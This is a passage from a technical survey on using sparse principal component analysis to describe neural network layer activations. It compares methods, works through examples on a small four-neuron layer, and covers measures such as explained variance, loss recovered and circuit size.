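This objective uses the fact that PCA can be written as a regression. If one predicts the scores of a principal component from the neurons, with a ridge penalty of any positive strength λ, the coefficients are the principal component multiplied by d²/(d² + λ), where d is the corresponding singular value of X. Because the penalty changes only the vector's length, minimising the objective without the L1 term gives ordinary PCA once the weights are rescaled to unit length. The ridge term is included because, with more neurons than inputs, many sets of weights produce identical scores,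 so ordinary regression has no unique solution. The lasso alone also could not select more neurons than there are inputs.

USLPCA, a method that Adachi and Trendafilov published in 2016, makes the loadings sparse. It minimises

‖X − TPᵀ‖², subject to TᵀT = I and exactly k nonzero loadings in each component.

The scores are uncorrelated by construction. For fixed scores, the best unrestricted loadings are XᵀT, and the best sparse loadings keep the k largest entries of each column. Van Deun, Wilderjans and colleagues (2011) explain in *A flexible framework for sparse simultaneous component based data integration* that estimating weights, unlike estimating loadings, is a regression on the variables, so sparse loadings need no ridge term even when variables outnumber observations.

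Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, compare the two methods on a matrix with five rows and three columns, which can stand for five inputs and three neurons. They built it from two uncorrelated components with loadings (2, 1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41, 2). The middle neuron depends on both components. Its value is always the sum of the outer two values divided by 1.41 (the first row is 0.63, 0.52 and 0.11), so two components can reproduce the matrix perfectly.

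Each sparse method was run from the ordinary principal components and from 100 random starting points, because the result can depend on where it starts. The table gives the weights and loadings of both components.

| Method | Component weights | Loadings | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | (0.50, 0.71, 0.50) and (0.71, 0, −0.71) | the same as the weights | 100% |
| Sparse weights, PCA start | (0, 1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0, −0.71) | (0.50, 0.71, 0.50) and (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 100% |
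| Sparse weights, best random start | (0.83, 0.56, 0) and (0, 0.02, 1.14) | (0.82, 0.57, −0.01) and (−0.28, 0.42, 0.87) | 100% |
| Sparse loadings, PCA start | (0.30, 0.23, 0.03) and (0.26, −0.10, −0.39) | (1.85, 1.85, 0) and (0.77, 0, −1.85) | 90.2% |
| Sparse loadings, best random start | (0.38, 0.18, −0.13) and (−0.13, 0.18, 0.38) | (2, 1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41, 2) | 100% |

Only the last row recovers the loadings used to generate the data. Its weights are dense because the middle neuron mixes the two components. Computing the first score therefore requires subtracting a small multiple of neuron 3's activation to cancel the second component's contribution.

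In the second row, the first component uses only neuron 2 but has exactly the same scores as the dense principal component. Neurons 1 and 3 are redundant for computing this score because they always add up to 1.41 times neuron 2, so the dense sum 0.50x₁ + 0.71x₂ + 0.50x₃ equals 1.41x₂.

The L1 penalty is a convenient substitute for counting neurons, but the two can give different rankings even in a layer of three neurons. The second and third rows both reproduce the data perfectly, the second with three nonzero weights and the third with four. The method of Zou and colleagues gives the third row the better objective (5.11 against 5.66) because its weights have a smaller absolute sum (2.55 against 2.83). A criterion that counts neurons would rank the second row higher.

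On real data, the two methods differ most in how much variance they explain. Park and colleagues analysed 1,000 people's answers to a 120-item personality questionnaire, using five components with 24 nonzero coefficients in each. Sparse weights explained 32.3% of the variance and sparse loadings at most 27.3%. On 1,107 gene expression readings from 27 people, using three components with 107 nonzero coefficients in each, the figures were 36.6% and 16.4%. Much of this second gap was unavoidable because sparse loadings, unlike sparse weights, can explain variance only in readings that have a nonzero loading. The 321 nonzero loadings could cover at most 321 of the 1,107 readings, which all had the same variance, so sparse loadings could not have explained more than 29%.

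But in their simulations, the method with sparse loadings was better at identifying which coefficients were truly zero, even for data built from sparse weights, where both methods did badly. They recommend sparse weights for summarising data and sparse loadings for finding out which variables belong to which component. The criterion for networks puts retained performance first, which favours sparse weights, although nobody has compared the two on activations.

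### Sparse eigenvectors and sparse bases

Methods also differ in what they assume about the subspace that the components span. The matrix V of leading principal components has a row for each neuron and a column for each component. In row sparsity, most rows of V are zero, so most neurons have zero weight in every leading component. The leading eigenvectors of S are then sparse, and they stay sparse under any rotation within the subspace because rows of zeros stay zero. In column sparsity, the subspace has an orthogonal basis of sparse vectors, but the eigenvectors themselves may be dense.

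The four-neuron layer is column sparse but not row sparse. Its two leading components involve all four neurons, so V has no zero rows, but rotating them gives one component for each of the two pairs. A method designed for sparse eigenvectors will either leave the components dense or distort them by removing neurons that matter.

Row sparsity is plausible for gene expression data, where most genes may have nothing to do with the disease under study. It is less plausible for a network, because training gives most neurons some use. A layer in which every neuron contributes to just a few things would be column sparse. Whether real layers are close to column sparse is an empirical question, and Chen notes that the long-standing practice of rotating components to make them readable presupposes a sparse basis.

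### The alternating elastic-net procedure

Zou and colleagues minimise their objective by alternating between updating the weights with the loadings fixed and updating the loadings with the weights fixed. Each update is a standard problem.

1. Set P to the first q ordinary principal components.
2. For each component j, compute the target scores Xpⱼ and predict them from the neurons, using regression with both the ridge and the L1 penalty (the elastic net). The coefficients are the new weights wⱼ.
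3. With W fixed, compute the singular value decomposition XᵀXW = UDVᵀ and set P = UVᵀ. This is the matrix with perpendicular unit columns that gives the best reconstruction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops changing, then rescale each wⱼ to unit length.

If the ridge penalty becomes very large, step 2 reduces to soft-thresholding. The new weights are the entries of XᵀXpⱼ, each moved towards zero by λ₁ⱼ/2, stopping at zero. If λ₁ⱼ/2 is 0.1, for example, 0.65 becomes 0.55, −0.30 becomes −0.20 and 0.08 becomes 0. Zou and colleagues recommend this version when there are thousands of variables.

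Their standard example is 13 measurements of each of 180 timber pit props. Six ordinary components, with 78 coefficients, explain 86.9% of the variance. Their six sparse components explain 75.8% with only 18 nonzero coefficients, while the earlier method of Jolliffe and colleagues explains 69.3% with 47. Keeping only the 18 largest coefficients of the ordinary components explains 71.9%.

Deletion can also select the wrong variables. In an artificial example, Zou and colleagues generated ten variables from three hidden factors, two of which were strongly correlated. The best first component used variables 5 to 8, which all measured one factor. Variables 9 and 10 measured the factor correlated with it, and their coefficients in the dense component were slightly larger (0.401 against 0.395). Keeping the four largest coefficients therefore selected variables 9 and 10 and dropped two of the correct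 ones, while the elastic-net procedure chose the right four. On a dataset of 16,063 genes, however, deletion always explained slightly more variance than the elastic-net procedure for the same number of genes.

These percentages use the adjusted variance of Zou and colleagues, which counts only the part of each component's variance that earlier components do not predict. Without this adjustment, adding up the variances of components with correlated scores can count the same variation twice. For the two pairs in the four-neuron layer, the adjusted total is 89.4%, although the pairs reconstruct exactly 90% of the variance. The difference is small here, but figures from papers that use different measures are not strictly comparable.

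The four-neuron layer also shows a limitation of the procedure. Step 1 starts from the dense components (1,1,1,1)/2 and (1,1,−1,−1)/2. Multiplying them by S gives (1,1,1,1) and (0.8,0.8,−0.8,−0.8). The entries within each vector have the same size, so soft-thresholding shrinks them equally. A threshold below 0.8 leaves both components dense, and a threshold between 0.8 and 1 deletes the second one. Step 3 then returns the same P, and the procedure never reaches the two pairs, even though the pairs have the same reconstruction error and a smaller penalty. A slight asymmetry in the data would start rotating the components towards the pairs, but the procedure doesn't search for the best rotation directly.

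### Polar, rotate, shrink

Chen's sparse component analysis includes that missing step. It approximates the data as X ≈ ZBYᵀ, where Z is an n-by-q matrix and Y a p-by-q matrix, both with perpendicular columns of unit length. Y contains the sparse components, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries may not exceed a limit γ. The q-by-q matrix B can take any values. The singular value decomposition requires the matrix in this position to be diagonal, and relaxing that requirement permits rotation.

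The procedure initializes Z and Y with the leading singular vectors, then alternates between updating each one. To update Y, it computes XᵀZ and then takes three steps.

1. **Polar.** Replace XᵀZ by the nearest matrix with perpendicular unit columns. If its singular value decomposition is UDVᵀ, this matrix is UVᵀ, the same construction as in step 3 of the elastic-net procedure.
2. **Rotate.** Apply the varimax rotation, an old technique from psychology that makes the entries of each column either large or close to zero.
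3. **Shrink.** Soft-threshold all the entries, with the threshold chosen so that the absolute values add up to γ.

The update of Z is simply the polar step applied to XY. The two updates alternate until the result settles.

Varimax searches for the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared entries within each column. For columns of unit length, this means maximising the sum of the fourth powers of all entries. The sum of squares is fixed, so the sum of fourth powers is largest when a few entries are big and the rest are near zero. In the four-neuron layer, the dense pair has eight entries of size 1/2, whose fourth powers sum to 0.5. After a rotation by 45 degrees, four entries have size 1/√2 and the rest are zero, which raises the sum to 1.0, the maximum for any rotation of this pair, so one round of the procedure finds the two pairs. Chen also tried minimising the sum of absolute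 values directly, but that function has corners wherever an entry is zero, and the algorithm hardly converged.

The default limit is γ = √(pq). If each component had m nonzero entries of equal size, the absolute values would add up to q√m, which equals the default when m = p/q. In effect, the default gives each component an equal share of the neurons, which is exactly right for the four-neuron layer. With 30 components in a layer of 4,096 neurons, each gets about 137 neurons, or more if the coefficients vary in size. Components of 20 neurons require a stricter limit.

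Chen's Proposition 1 compares the two forms of approximation. For any data matrix, and any constraints on Z and Y,

min ‖X − ZBYᵀ‖ ≤ min ‖X − ZDYᵀ‖,

where B is unrestricted and D must be diagonal. The proof is short. A diagonal matrix is one of the values B may take, so allowing all the others cannot increase the smallest error. For fixed Z and Y with perpendicular unit columns, the best choice is B = ZᵀXY, which is usually not diagonal, so the error is usually smaller.

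Allowing B to have off-diagonal entries adds q² − q parameters. That is 240 with 16 components and 870 with 30, which is negligible next to the tens of millions of entries that Z would have for a million tokens. The more noticeable drawback is that the components become harder to interpret. When B is not diagonal, their scores are correlated, as they were for the two pairs, so the reader can no longer treat them as separate sources of variance.

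The proposition does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the minimum, so Chen tested it on 30 artificial datasets. Each had 100 observations of 100 variables, built from 16 sparse components plus a little noise. All the methods had to produce components with the same sum of absolute values. Sparse component analysis came closest to the variance explained by ordinary PCA at every number of components up to 16. The method of Zou and colleagues explained less than half as much as PCA, and two other well-known methods fell in between. For 16 components, Chen's algorithm took 10 to 65 rounds and about one second, while the method of Zou and colleagues took at least 470 rounds and 56 seconds.

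The simulation favoured the winning method. Chen mixed the scores with a random rotation, so the sparse components were generally not the eigenvectors of the data, and only a method that rotates was likely to recover them easily. The result shows how much variance the other methods can lose when a sparse basis exists but the eigenvectors are dense, though it does not show that activations have this structure.

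Chen tested the method on real data with sparse structure, the activity of 17,499 genes in 8,451 human pancreas cells, and asked for nine very sparse components. Five of them contained a single gene, and the largest contained 61. One of the single genes, SST, was enough to identify a particular cell type. The computation took about five minutes on one processor, so the method can handle a matrix with thousands of columns, although nearly 90% of the entries in this one were zero.

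### Inherently sparse components

Penalties and thresholds impose sparsity whether or not the data have it. Bauer (2025), in *Beyond Regularization*, proposes using only the zeros already in the data. The method divides the variables into blocks so that variables in different blocks are uncorrelated, then runs ordinary PCA within each block and sets the loadings on all other variables to zero. The components are perpendicular by construction, and their variances can be added without double counting.

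On a dataset of 12,600 gene expression readings from 34 prostate tumours, the method found 572 blocks. One block of 219 genes accounted for 66.8% of the total variance, and its first two components had correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 with the first two ordinary components. Larger blocks produce less sparse components. On a second dataset, of lymphomas, the first two components involved 1,901 of 4,026 genes.

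Bauer also simulated mistakes in finding the blocks. Using half the true number of blocks still gave better estimates than ignoring the blocks. Splitting the variables wrongly did much more harm and led to large overestimates of the variance, so Bauer advises splitting only when the evidence is strong.

The method is difficult to apply to networks because correlations between groups of neurons are rarely exactly zero. In the four-neuron layer, the correlation between the pairs is 0.1. With 100 inputs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is also about 0.1, so a test might well miss the correlation, and the method would then treat the pairs as separate blocks and return the two sparse components. With a million independent inputs, the standard error is about 0.001, so the test would detect the correlation, and the method would treat the whole layer as a single block and return the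 dense components. An investigator could set a tolerance below which correlations count as zero, but the method was meant to avoid that kind of threshold.

### Preparing the activations

All of these methods assume centred data. This matters for neurons whose nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, because their averages are positive. If the four neurons each had an average of 1, then without centring, the apparent variance along (1,1,1,1)/2 would rise from 2 to 6, and the first component would mostly describe the average activation. The averages have to be added back to a reconstruction before later layers run on it, so they are part of the explanation, although a count of nonzero coefficients leaves them out.

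Scaling has more influence on sparse components than on dense ones, because it affects which neurons are selected. Suppose neuron 3 had three times its original standard deviation, with all correlations unchanged. The best two-neuron component would then have coefficients of about 0.96 on neuron 3 and 0.27 on neuron 4, making it almost a copy of neuron 3. An L1 penalty also favors neurons with large values, because they need only small weights to affect the score and so incur a smaller penalty. Zou and colleagues prefer to divide each variable by its standard deviation when scales differ, and Van Deun and colleagues assume such scaling throughout. In ordinary PCA and in methods with uncorrelated scores, this makes each loading the correlation between a variable and a component, provided the scores are also suitably scaled. The weights can be converted back to the original units without losing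 sparsity, because every zero stays zero.

Scaling can cause problems for neurons that almost always output 0. A neuron that outputs 1 on one token in 100,000 and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so after scaling its value on that token is about 316. A handful of tokens can then account for much of a component's variance. It is sensible to exclude neurons below a minimum variance, as Chen did with genes that did not vary at all. Whether to scale the rest depends on which version retains more performance with the same number of neurons, which is easy to test.

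Memory seldom limits the number of inputs. The elastic-net procedure uses the data only through XᵀX, and one can rearrange Chen's updates of Y to do the same. An investigator can therefore process tokens in batches, adding each batch's contribution to the averages and to XᵀX, then discarding its activations. At 32-bit precision, XᵀX for 4,096 neurons takes 67 megabytes, while the activations for a million tokens take 16 gigabytes.

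The number of tokens needed depends on what the components should capture. A million tokens are enough to estimate common correlations precisely, but a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens will appear only about ten times. Tokens from the same document also resemble each other, so many short extracts from different documents are more informative than a few long ones.

The components should be evaluated on texts that were not used to fit them. In Park and colleagues' noisiest simulations, where half of the variance was noise, the fitted components explained slightly more variance than the true ones because they had also fitted some of the noise. Each document should be used only for fitting or only for evaluation, since having neighbouring tokens in both sets would hide this overfitting.

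## Trading sparsity against retained performance

Fitting sparse components requires choosing how many components to use, q, and how many neurons each may involve, k. Raising either one lets the description keep more of the layer but also makes it longer. An investigator can fit components for many combinations of q and k, measure how much each description keeps, and plot that amount against the description's length. The point that the criterion selects on this curve depends on the measure and the stopping rule.

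### Components and neurons per component

We can work out the whole curve for the four-neuron layer by hand. The table gives the largest share of variance that q components can reproduce if each component combines at most k neurons and uses the same coefficients as weights and loadings.

| | 1 neuron each | 2 neurons each | 3 neurons each | 4 neurons each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 component | 25% | 45% | 45.6% | 50% |
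| 2 components | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 components | 75% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 components | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the top row, the second neuron adds 20 percentage points and the third only 0.6, so the curve bends at two neurons. The fourth adds 4.4 because it completes the second pair. With two components, the curve also bends at two neurons per component, then stays at 90%, the limit set by ordinary PCA.

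The table also shows why the number of components, q, needs a limit as well as the number of nonzero coefficients. Four nonzero coefficients allow one component of four neurons (50%), two components of two (90%) or four components of one (100%). A criterion that counted only nonzero coefficients would choose the last option, which lists the neurons without summarising them. The same is true of any layer, since p single-neuron components reproduce p neurons perfectly. An investigator therefore has to fix q separately or add a penalty for each component.

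The figures change if the loadings are allowed to differ from the weights. A component computed from neuron 1 alone then explains 41.5% of the variance instead of 25%, because its score also predicts most of neuron 2. The best two-neuron component now adds one neuron from each pair, such as neurons 1 and 3, and explains 45.9%, against 45.6% for neurons 1 and 2. Three neurons reach 48.4% and four reach 50%, so the sharp bend at two neurons disappears. Two components of one neuron each, one from each pair, explain 82%. Methods with sparse weights can therefore keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop the rest, and a reader who looks only at the weights would not learn that the group exists.

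### Variance explained when scores are correlated

Camacho, Smilde and colleagues warned in *All Sparse PCA Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Useful. Part I* (2019) that the usual formulas for variance explained do not apply directly to sparse components, because their scores are usually correlated. Chavent and Chavent (2024) give an extreme example of double counting in *From explained variance of correlated components to PCA without orthogonality constraints*. Data with singular values 3, 2 and 1 have a total variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Two different directions close to the first principal component each have a variance of about 9, so their variances add up to about 18, more than the data contain.

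There are two common corrections. One is the adjusted variance of Zou and colleagues. If rⱼ is what remains of the j-th column of scores after subtracting what the earlier columns predict, the share explained is

Σⱼ ‖rⱼ‖² / ‖X‖².

For the two pairs of neurons, the variance of the second score falls by 0.2²/1.8, or about 0.02, which is why the adjusted figure was 89.4%. The other correction, subspace variance, is the share of variance that remains after projecting the activations onto the space spanned by all the components, which here is 90%.

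Chavent and Chavent object to the second measure because it can ignore correlation between the scores. For the two pairs, it equals the plain sum of the variances, 1.8 + 1.8, although the scores are slightly correlated. One of the measures they accept gives 89.7% for the two pairs. It treats the components symmetrically, while the adjusted variance can depend on their order. Subspace variance still seems the better choice for the criterion studied here, because later layers receive only the reconstruction, which doesn't depend on how the components divide the variance.

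Percentages of explained variance can also use different denominators. *Orthogonal Sparse PCA and Covariance Estimation via Procrustes Reformulation* (2016) describes a percentage that divides the adjusted variance by the variance of the same number of ordinary components, instead of by the total. The two pairs would then score 99.4%. This percentage shows how much variance is lost to sparsity, but not how much the ordinary components already leave out.

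No q directions can explain more variance than the first q principal components, so a sparse PCA result that appears to do so contains a mistake. *Cross-subject network investigation of the EEG microstructure*, a study of brain recordings during sleep, reports that three sparse components account for more than 85% of the variance and that ordinary PCA would need more than five to match them. This is impossible if both figures are shares of the same total. A likely explanation is that variance shared between the sparse components was counted more than once.

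### Loss recovered

To measure retained performance, the investigator records the network's loss on new texts while the later layers run on the reconstructions. The result is easier to interpret next to a baseline in which every activation is replaced by the layer's mean. This is what a description with no components would provide. The share of loss recovered is

(L_mean − L_sub) / (L_mean − L_orig),

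where L_orig is the network's original loss, L_mean the loss with the mean activation and L_sub the loss with the reconstruction. If these are 3.0, 8.0 and 3.5, the share is 4.5/5.0, or 90%.

A recovery of 90% can still involve considerable damage. Language model loss is usually the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the loss rises by 0.5, the geometric mean of q falls to about 61% of its earlier value.

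A poor baseline makes the figure look better. If the investigator sets the activations to zero instead of their mean, and the loss rises to 28, the same reconstruction recovers 24.5/25, or 98%. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had this problem in the GPT-4 replacement test described earlier. Measured against zeros, their SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, although the remaining increase in loss was equivalent to a tenfold cut in training computation. They consider the equivalent amount of training computation a more natural measure, but it requires knowing how loss falls with computation for that family of models.

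The opposite problem arises when the baseline raises the loss only slightly. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP, so replacing one MLP's activations with their mean may raise the loss only from 3.0 to 3.1. A reconstruction with a loss of 3.05 then recovers 50%, although it raises the loss by only a tenth as much as in the first example. It is therefore best to report the three losses as well as the share recovered.

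Average loss can also stay the same while individual predictions change, if some improve and others get worse. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's full set of output probabilities before and after the replacement. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

Reconstructions can contain values that the network never produces. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) points out that PCA can give neurons negative values even if their nonlinearity rules these out. Suppose the four neurons each have a mean of 1, and an input raises neurons 1 and 2 by 4, so the activation is (5, 5, 1, 1). A description that keeps only the dense component (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 rebuilds it as (3, 3, −1, −1). Later layers have never received such an input, so some of the lost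 performance may come from the negative values rather than from missing information. In this example, the sparse component for the first pair rebuilds the activation exactly.

### When variance explained is enough

Measuring performance takes more work than measuring variance, so it would be convenient if the two always agreed. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out conditions under which they do. Their completeness score is a version of loss recovered for classifiers:

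(A_sub − A_random) / (A_orig − A_random),

where A_orig is the network's accuracy, A_sub its accuracy on activations rebuilt from the scores, and A_random the accuracy of guessing. One of their networks recognised 50 kinds of animal with an accuracy of 90%. A description that let it reach 80% would have a completeness of 0.78/0.88, or 89%. They rebuild the activations with a small trained network, which is more lenient than a fixed set of loadings because it can learn to fill in some of what the scores leave out.

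Yeh and colleagues prove that the first q principal components maximise a squared-error version of this score under three main conditions. The layers after the chosen one must preserve distances, so that any two outputs are as far apart as the activations that produced them. The network's outputs must match the correct labels exactly. The scores and the reconstruction must be linear in the activations.

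Among all choices of q directions, PCA gives the smallest squared error in reconstructing the activations. If later layers preserve distances, the error in the outputs is the same size, and if the original outputs equal the labels, it is also the error in predicting the labels. PCA therefore minimizes all three. The argument doesn't require dense components, so under the same conditions, the sparse components that explain the most variance would also retain the most performance, and there would be no need to run the network to find them.

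Real networks don't meet the first condition. A classifier that turns 4,096 neuron values into 50 probabilities has to give nearly the same output for many different activations, so it ignores most of the distances between them. It may also react strongly to small differences. Yeh and colleagues point to networks' known sensitivity to tiny input changes, and call their own assumptions "extremely stringent".

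In one example, explained variance and retained performance disagree completely. A layer's neurons are each independently on or off with equal probability, and the output depends on whether an odd number of them are on. If any neuron is left out, the output is equally likely to be either value, so every description that omits a neuron has a completeness of zero. With ten neurons, a description of nine explains 90% of the variance but retains no performance. The performance curve stays at zero until the last neuron is included, so it has no useful bend.

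The disagreement is milder in trained networks. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied SAEs to both layers of a small transformer that models how people's illnesses progress. The reconstructions explained more than 99.7% of the variance in each layer but preserved only 98.6% and 98.1% of the model's top predictions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that, at the same reconstruction error, SAEs that keep a fixed number of active directions increased loss less than other types did. *SPARE* (2026), which used PCA to compress the memory of two language models, likewise concluded that the smallest reconstruction error does not necessarily give the best task performance.

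Searching for directions with performance in mind from the start can therefore help. Yeh and colleagues built artificial images from 15 shapes, of which only five mattered for the labels, and had each method find five directions. Participants then tried to name the shape behind each direction from example image patches. They identified 3.9 of the five shapes on average with PCA, 3.8 with a clustering method, and all five with a method that optimised completeness. That method also favoured directions whose closest examples resembled each other, so completeness may not explain all of the improvement, but the score fell substantially when the researchers removed the completeness term.

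### Choosing a point on the curve

The four common ways to choose a point on the trade-off between sparsity and variance explained can give different answers, even for a single component of the four-neuron layer. With one, two, three and four neurons, that component explained 25%, 45%, 45.6% and 50% of the variance.

One way to choose how sparse a description should be is to set a tolerance for lost performance and take the sparsest description that meets it. Two of the four neurons are enough if a sparse component must explain at least 90% as much variance as the best dense one, but all four are needed at 92%. Yeh and colleagues used a tolerance when they advised weighting interpretability as heavily as possible while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95.

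With a fixed budget, the investigator instead decides how long a description people can read and takes the best one of that length. A budget of three neurons would include the third even though it adds only 0.6 points. SAEs that keep a fixed number of active directions follow this rule. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues prefer it to an L1 penalty partly because it simplifies comparisons between models, and partly because the penalty shrinks the values it doesn't set to zero.

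One can also look for the bend in the curve, which is at two neurons here, but many real curves have no clear bend. For example, the reconstruction error of the SAEs of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues falls roughly as a power law as the dictionary grows. On a pure power law, each doubling in size removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so no size stands out. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. It appears to bend on ordinary axes, but the position of the bend depends on the range plotted.

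The last option is to set a penalty per nonzero coefficient and maximise retained performance minus the total penalty. With a penalty between 2.5 and 20 percentage points per neuron, the best component has two neurons. Below 2.5 it has four, and just above 20 it has one. No penalty selects three neurons, because three retain 45.6%, which is less than the 47.5% halfway between the values for two and four. Varying the penalty can therefore miss solutions that a tolerance or a budget would find. The L1 penalty applies to the size of the coefficients instead of their number. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) applied a form of sparse PCA to images and adjusted one of its two penalties until each image used about ten nonzero scores, so the penalty was a way to meet a budget.

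Each rule contains a number that the data do not determine, because how much performance is enough depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants a rough account of a layer may accept 80% of the loss recovered, while someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour may find 99% too low. If a description destroys a behaviour that matters on one token in 1,000 and raises the loss there by 5, the average loss rises by 0.005. With a gap of 5 between the baseline and the original loss, the share recovered falls by only 0.1 percentage points. An investigator who cares about this behaviour should measure the loss on those tokens separately.

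Publishing the whole curve is more informative than publishing a single point. The measured curve is only a lower bound on the performance possible, since the algorithms may miss the best components for a given q and k. If performance falls when k rises, the algorithm may have found a bad solution, or the extra variance may not help the network. Rerunning the algorithm from other starting points can help tell these apart.

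### Curves from real networks

Nobody appears to have published a curve of retained performance for sparse PCA on a language model's activations. Such curves do exist for dense components and for networks trained to be sparse, and reconstruction figures give a limit on what sparse PCA could achieve.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, measured how a network's error changes with the number of dense principal components kept. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, using data on 3,363 nuclei. They then projected a layer's activations onto the first few principal components, converted the result back into activations and ran the rest of the network. They repeated this with different numbers of components and at several layers, and recorded the error in the predicted binding energy, the energy needed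 to take a nucleus apart.

A relatively small number of components recovered most of the performance, but some components with little variance were still meaningful. In the last hidden layer, the seventh component mainly tracked whether the numbers of protons and neutrons were odd or even, which has a small but real effect on binding energy. Keeping only the first few components would have discarded it. The networks were small and specialised, and the components were dense, so the result provides little evidence about how many neurons each component needs.

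*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares PCA with SAEs on language models, judging them only by how well they reconstruct activations. It sets aside the first principal component, which very large activations can dominate, and gives each method 64 coefficients per token to reconstruct the rest. Fixed PCA always uses the next 64 components, while adaptive PCA uses the 64 with the largest scores on each token. The table converts the reported errors into variance explained for three of the nine models.

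| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% | 64% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 57% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 41% | 75% |

The figures for fixed PCA are effectively an upper limit on the variance that sparse PCA can explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, 64 sparse components would leave at least about 69% of this variance unexplained, however many neurons they used. Matching the SAE would take many more components. Part of the SAE's advantage comes from choosing different directions for each token, which also helps adaptive PCA. Most of the rest presumably comes from its larger dictionary. These figures do not measure retained performance.

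*Graphical-model framework for automated annotation of cell identities in dense cellular images* applied sparse PCA to biological neurons, using recordings of activity across the whole brains of live animals. Three sparse components explained only 43% of the variance, compared with 70% for three ordinary ones, but they separated activity that the ordinary components had mixed. The first sparse component showed a steady decline, probably caused by fading of the fluorescent markers, and the cells in the second were more closely related to the animal's movements than those in the others. The researchers considered the 27-point loss worthwhile, but they couldn't test its effect on the brain's function the way one can test a neural network, by running the later layers on the reconstructed activations.

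The most detailed curve of size against performance comes from networks whose parameters, rather than components, are sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small transformers that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most parameters to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

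For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and the connections between them) that could do the task with a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%. They froze all units outside the circuit at their mean activation. They found circuits by minimising a combination of task loss and circuit size, then used the 0.15 limit to choose among them.

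At any given target loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. The circuit for closing strings needed only 12 units and 9 connections. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

Sparse PCA leaves the network unchanged and makes only the description sparse, so the factor of 16 doesn't predict how much it would shorten the description. But the comparison shows that the curve depends on the network as well as the method, since the same search with the same tolerance found much larger circuits in the dense model. Sparse PCA might likewise find no short description of a layer that spreads its computation over many neurons.

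*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found a similar difference for single neurons between a model that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time and a dense model with the same validation loss. A language model described each of 100 neurons and used the description to predict which new texts would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense one, where guessing would give 50%. Components made of the sparse model's neurons should therefore be easier to interpret.

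Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models to be sparse and found that, for a fixed total number of parameters, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

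## Which coordinates the sparsity is counted in

The number of nonzero coefficients in a component depends on the choice of axes. In the four-neuron layer, the direction (1,1,0,0)/√2 has two nonzero coefficients. If we replaced the first two axes with the sum and difference of neurons 1 and 2, rescaled to unit length, the same direction would have one nonzero coefficient, and neuron 1 by itself would have two. Counting nonzero coefficients is therefore a sensible measure of simplicity only if something about the network favours one set of axes.

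### The neuron basis

The nonlinearity in an MLP's hidden layer acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture singles out. Suppose two neurons receive the values 1 and −1, and the nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, so the outputs are 1 and 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before the nonlinearity, the incoming values become 0 and −1.41, and both outputs are zero. Rotating back afterwards can't recover the 1, so the rotated network computes a different function.

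Reordering the neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, and with this nonlinearity, rescaling them can too. For example, doubling the parameters that feed a neuron and halving its outgoing weights preserves the function but multiplies the neuron's variance by four. Sparse PCA on covariances may then select different neurons. This is a further argument for dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation, which cancels any such rescaling.

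The choice of axes can greatly affect how many units a circuit needs. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". For each of four sentence templates, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences. They then froze all but the top-ranked units at their means and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. This is despite the output being a linear function of the neurons, with no information that they lack. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons give smaller circuits because the nonlinearity makes them a privileged basis.

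### The residual stream

No nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of the residual stream one at a time. A layer reads the residual stream r by computing Ar, where A is a matrix of parameters, and writes to it by adding Bh, where B is another such matrix and h holds the layer's internal values. For any rotation Q, we can replace r by Qr, A by AQᵀ and B by QB. Every layer then reads AQᵀQr = Ar, exactly as before, so every neuron and every prediction is unchanged. (Many current models also rescale r to a standard length before each read. A rotation preserves length, and any separate factors for individual coordinates can first be absorbed into A.)

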